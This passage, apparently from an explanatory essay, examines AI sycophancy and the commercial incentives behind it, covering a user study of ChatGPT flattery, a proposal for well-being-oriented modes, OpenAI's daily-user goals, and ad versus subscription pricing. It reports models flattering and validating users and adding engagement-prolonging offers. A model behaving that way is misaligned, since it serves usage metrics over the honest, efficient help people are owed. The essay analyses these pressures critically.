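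*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users thought the offers at the end of replies, such as "Would you like me to...", were attempts to keep them engaged. An offer adds a turn when the user accepts it, but it may also save them from having to think of the next request, and we can't tell from the wording alone why a model learned to make it. Other users, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation, and the researchers argue against removing it entirely. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but the researchers selected posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so this figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT users as a whole.

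Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained for long-term well-being that people could switch on. They say the outcomes that matter, such as regret or progress towards a goal, appear days or weeks after a conversation, while approval is immediate and plentiful, so training tends to favour it. They propose measuring the delayed outcomes directly and letting people choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. They answer the objection that such a mode would be paternalistic by saying that people could always overrule its advice.

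This is a position paper that relies on argument and other people's experiments. Its main practical difficulty is that people have to want the mode. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, most people who had tried a neutral and a challenging assistant still preferred the sycophantic one. But 45.4% did not, and someone deciding in advance how they want an assistant to behave may choose differently from someone who has just enjoyed being agreed with. Survey-based rewards like YouTube's have a similar problem, because a survey at the end of a conversation comes too early to measure regret.

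### What companies say they optimise

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

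OpenAI's own record gives reason to doubt that last step, since people had been more likely to return each day to HH, the version it withdrew. Return rates can't show whether people find an assistant useful or flattering.

OpenAI's reported internal goals also concern whether users come back. GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less, and outside psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goal in an accompanying memo was 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman had declared a "code red". He wanted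 to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks while the company focused on ChatGPT's popularity.

A goal for daily users is compatible with a promise not to pursue time spent, because a person who asks one question a day counts as much towards the goal as one who talks for six hours. But the goal does give the company a reason to prefer whichever version brings more people back, which is the test HH passed.

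Advertising gives companies a more direct interest in how much people use their assistants. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced tests of labelled ads below answers for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Anthropic rejected ads in *Claude is a space to think*, arguing that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to increase how long people spend and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

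Both are statements of intent, and how companies earn money is easier to check. Advertisers can pay for each view of an ad or for each valid click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reported a leaked offer of $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the price at launch. At that price, if every reply carried an ad, the assistant that fixed the spreadsheet in one reply would earn 1.5 cents and the one that failed in four would earn 6 cents. If advertisers pay by the click, neither earns anything unless the person leaves the conversation to look at a product. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, so the company is explicitly offering more use in exchange for seeing ads.

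Under a fixed subscription, by contrast, extra turns use computing power and bring in no revenue as long as the customer renews, so the company has a reason to answer quickly and a reason to make the assistant hard to give up. Doing without ads doesn't entirely remove the incentive to increase use, because pricing by usage also rewards continued interaction, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Under such pricing, the four failed replies would again earn more than the one that worked.
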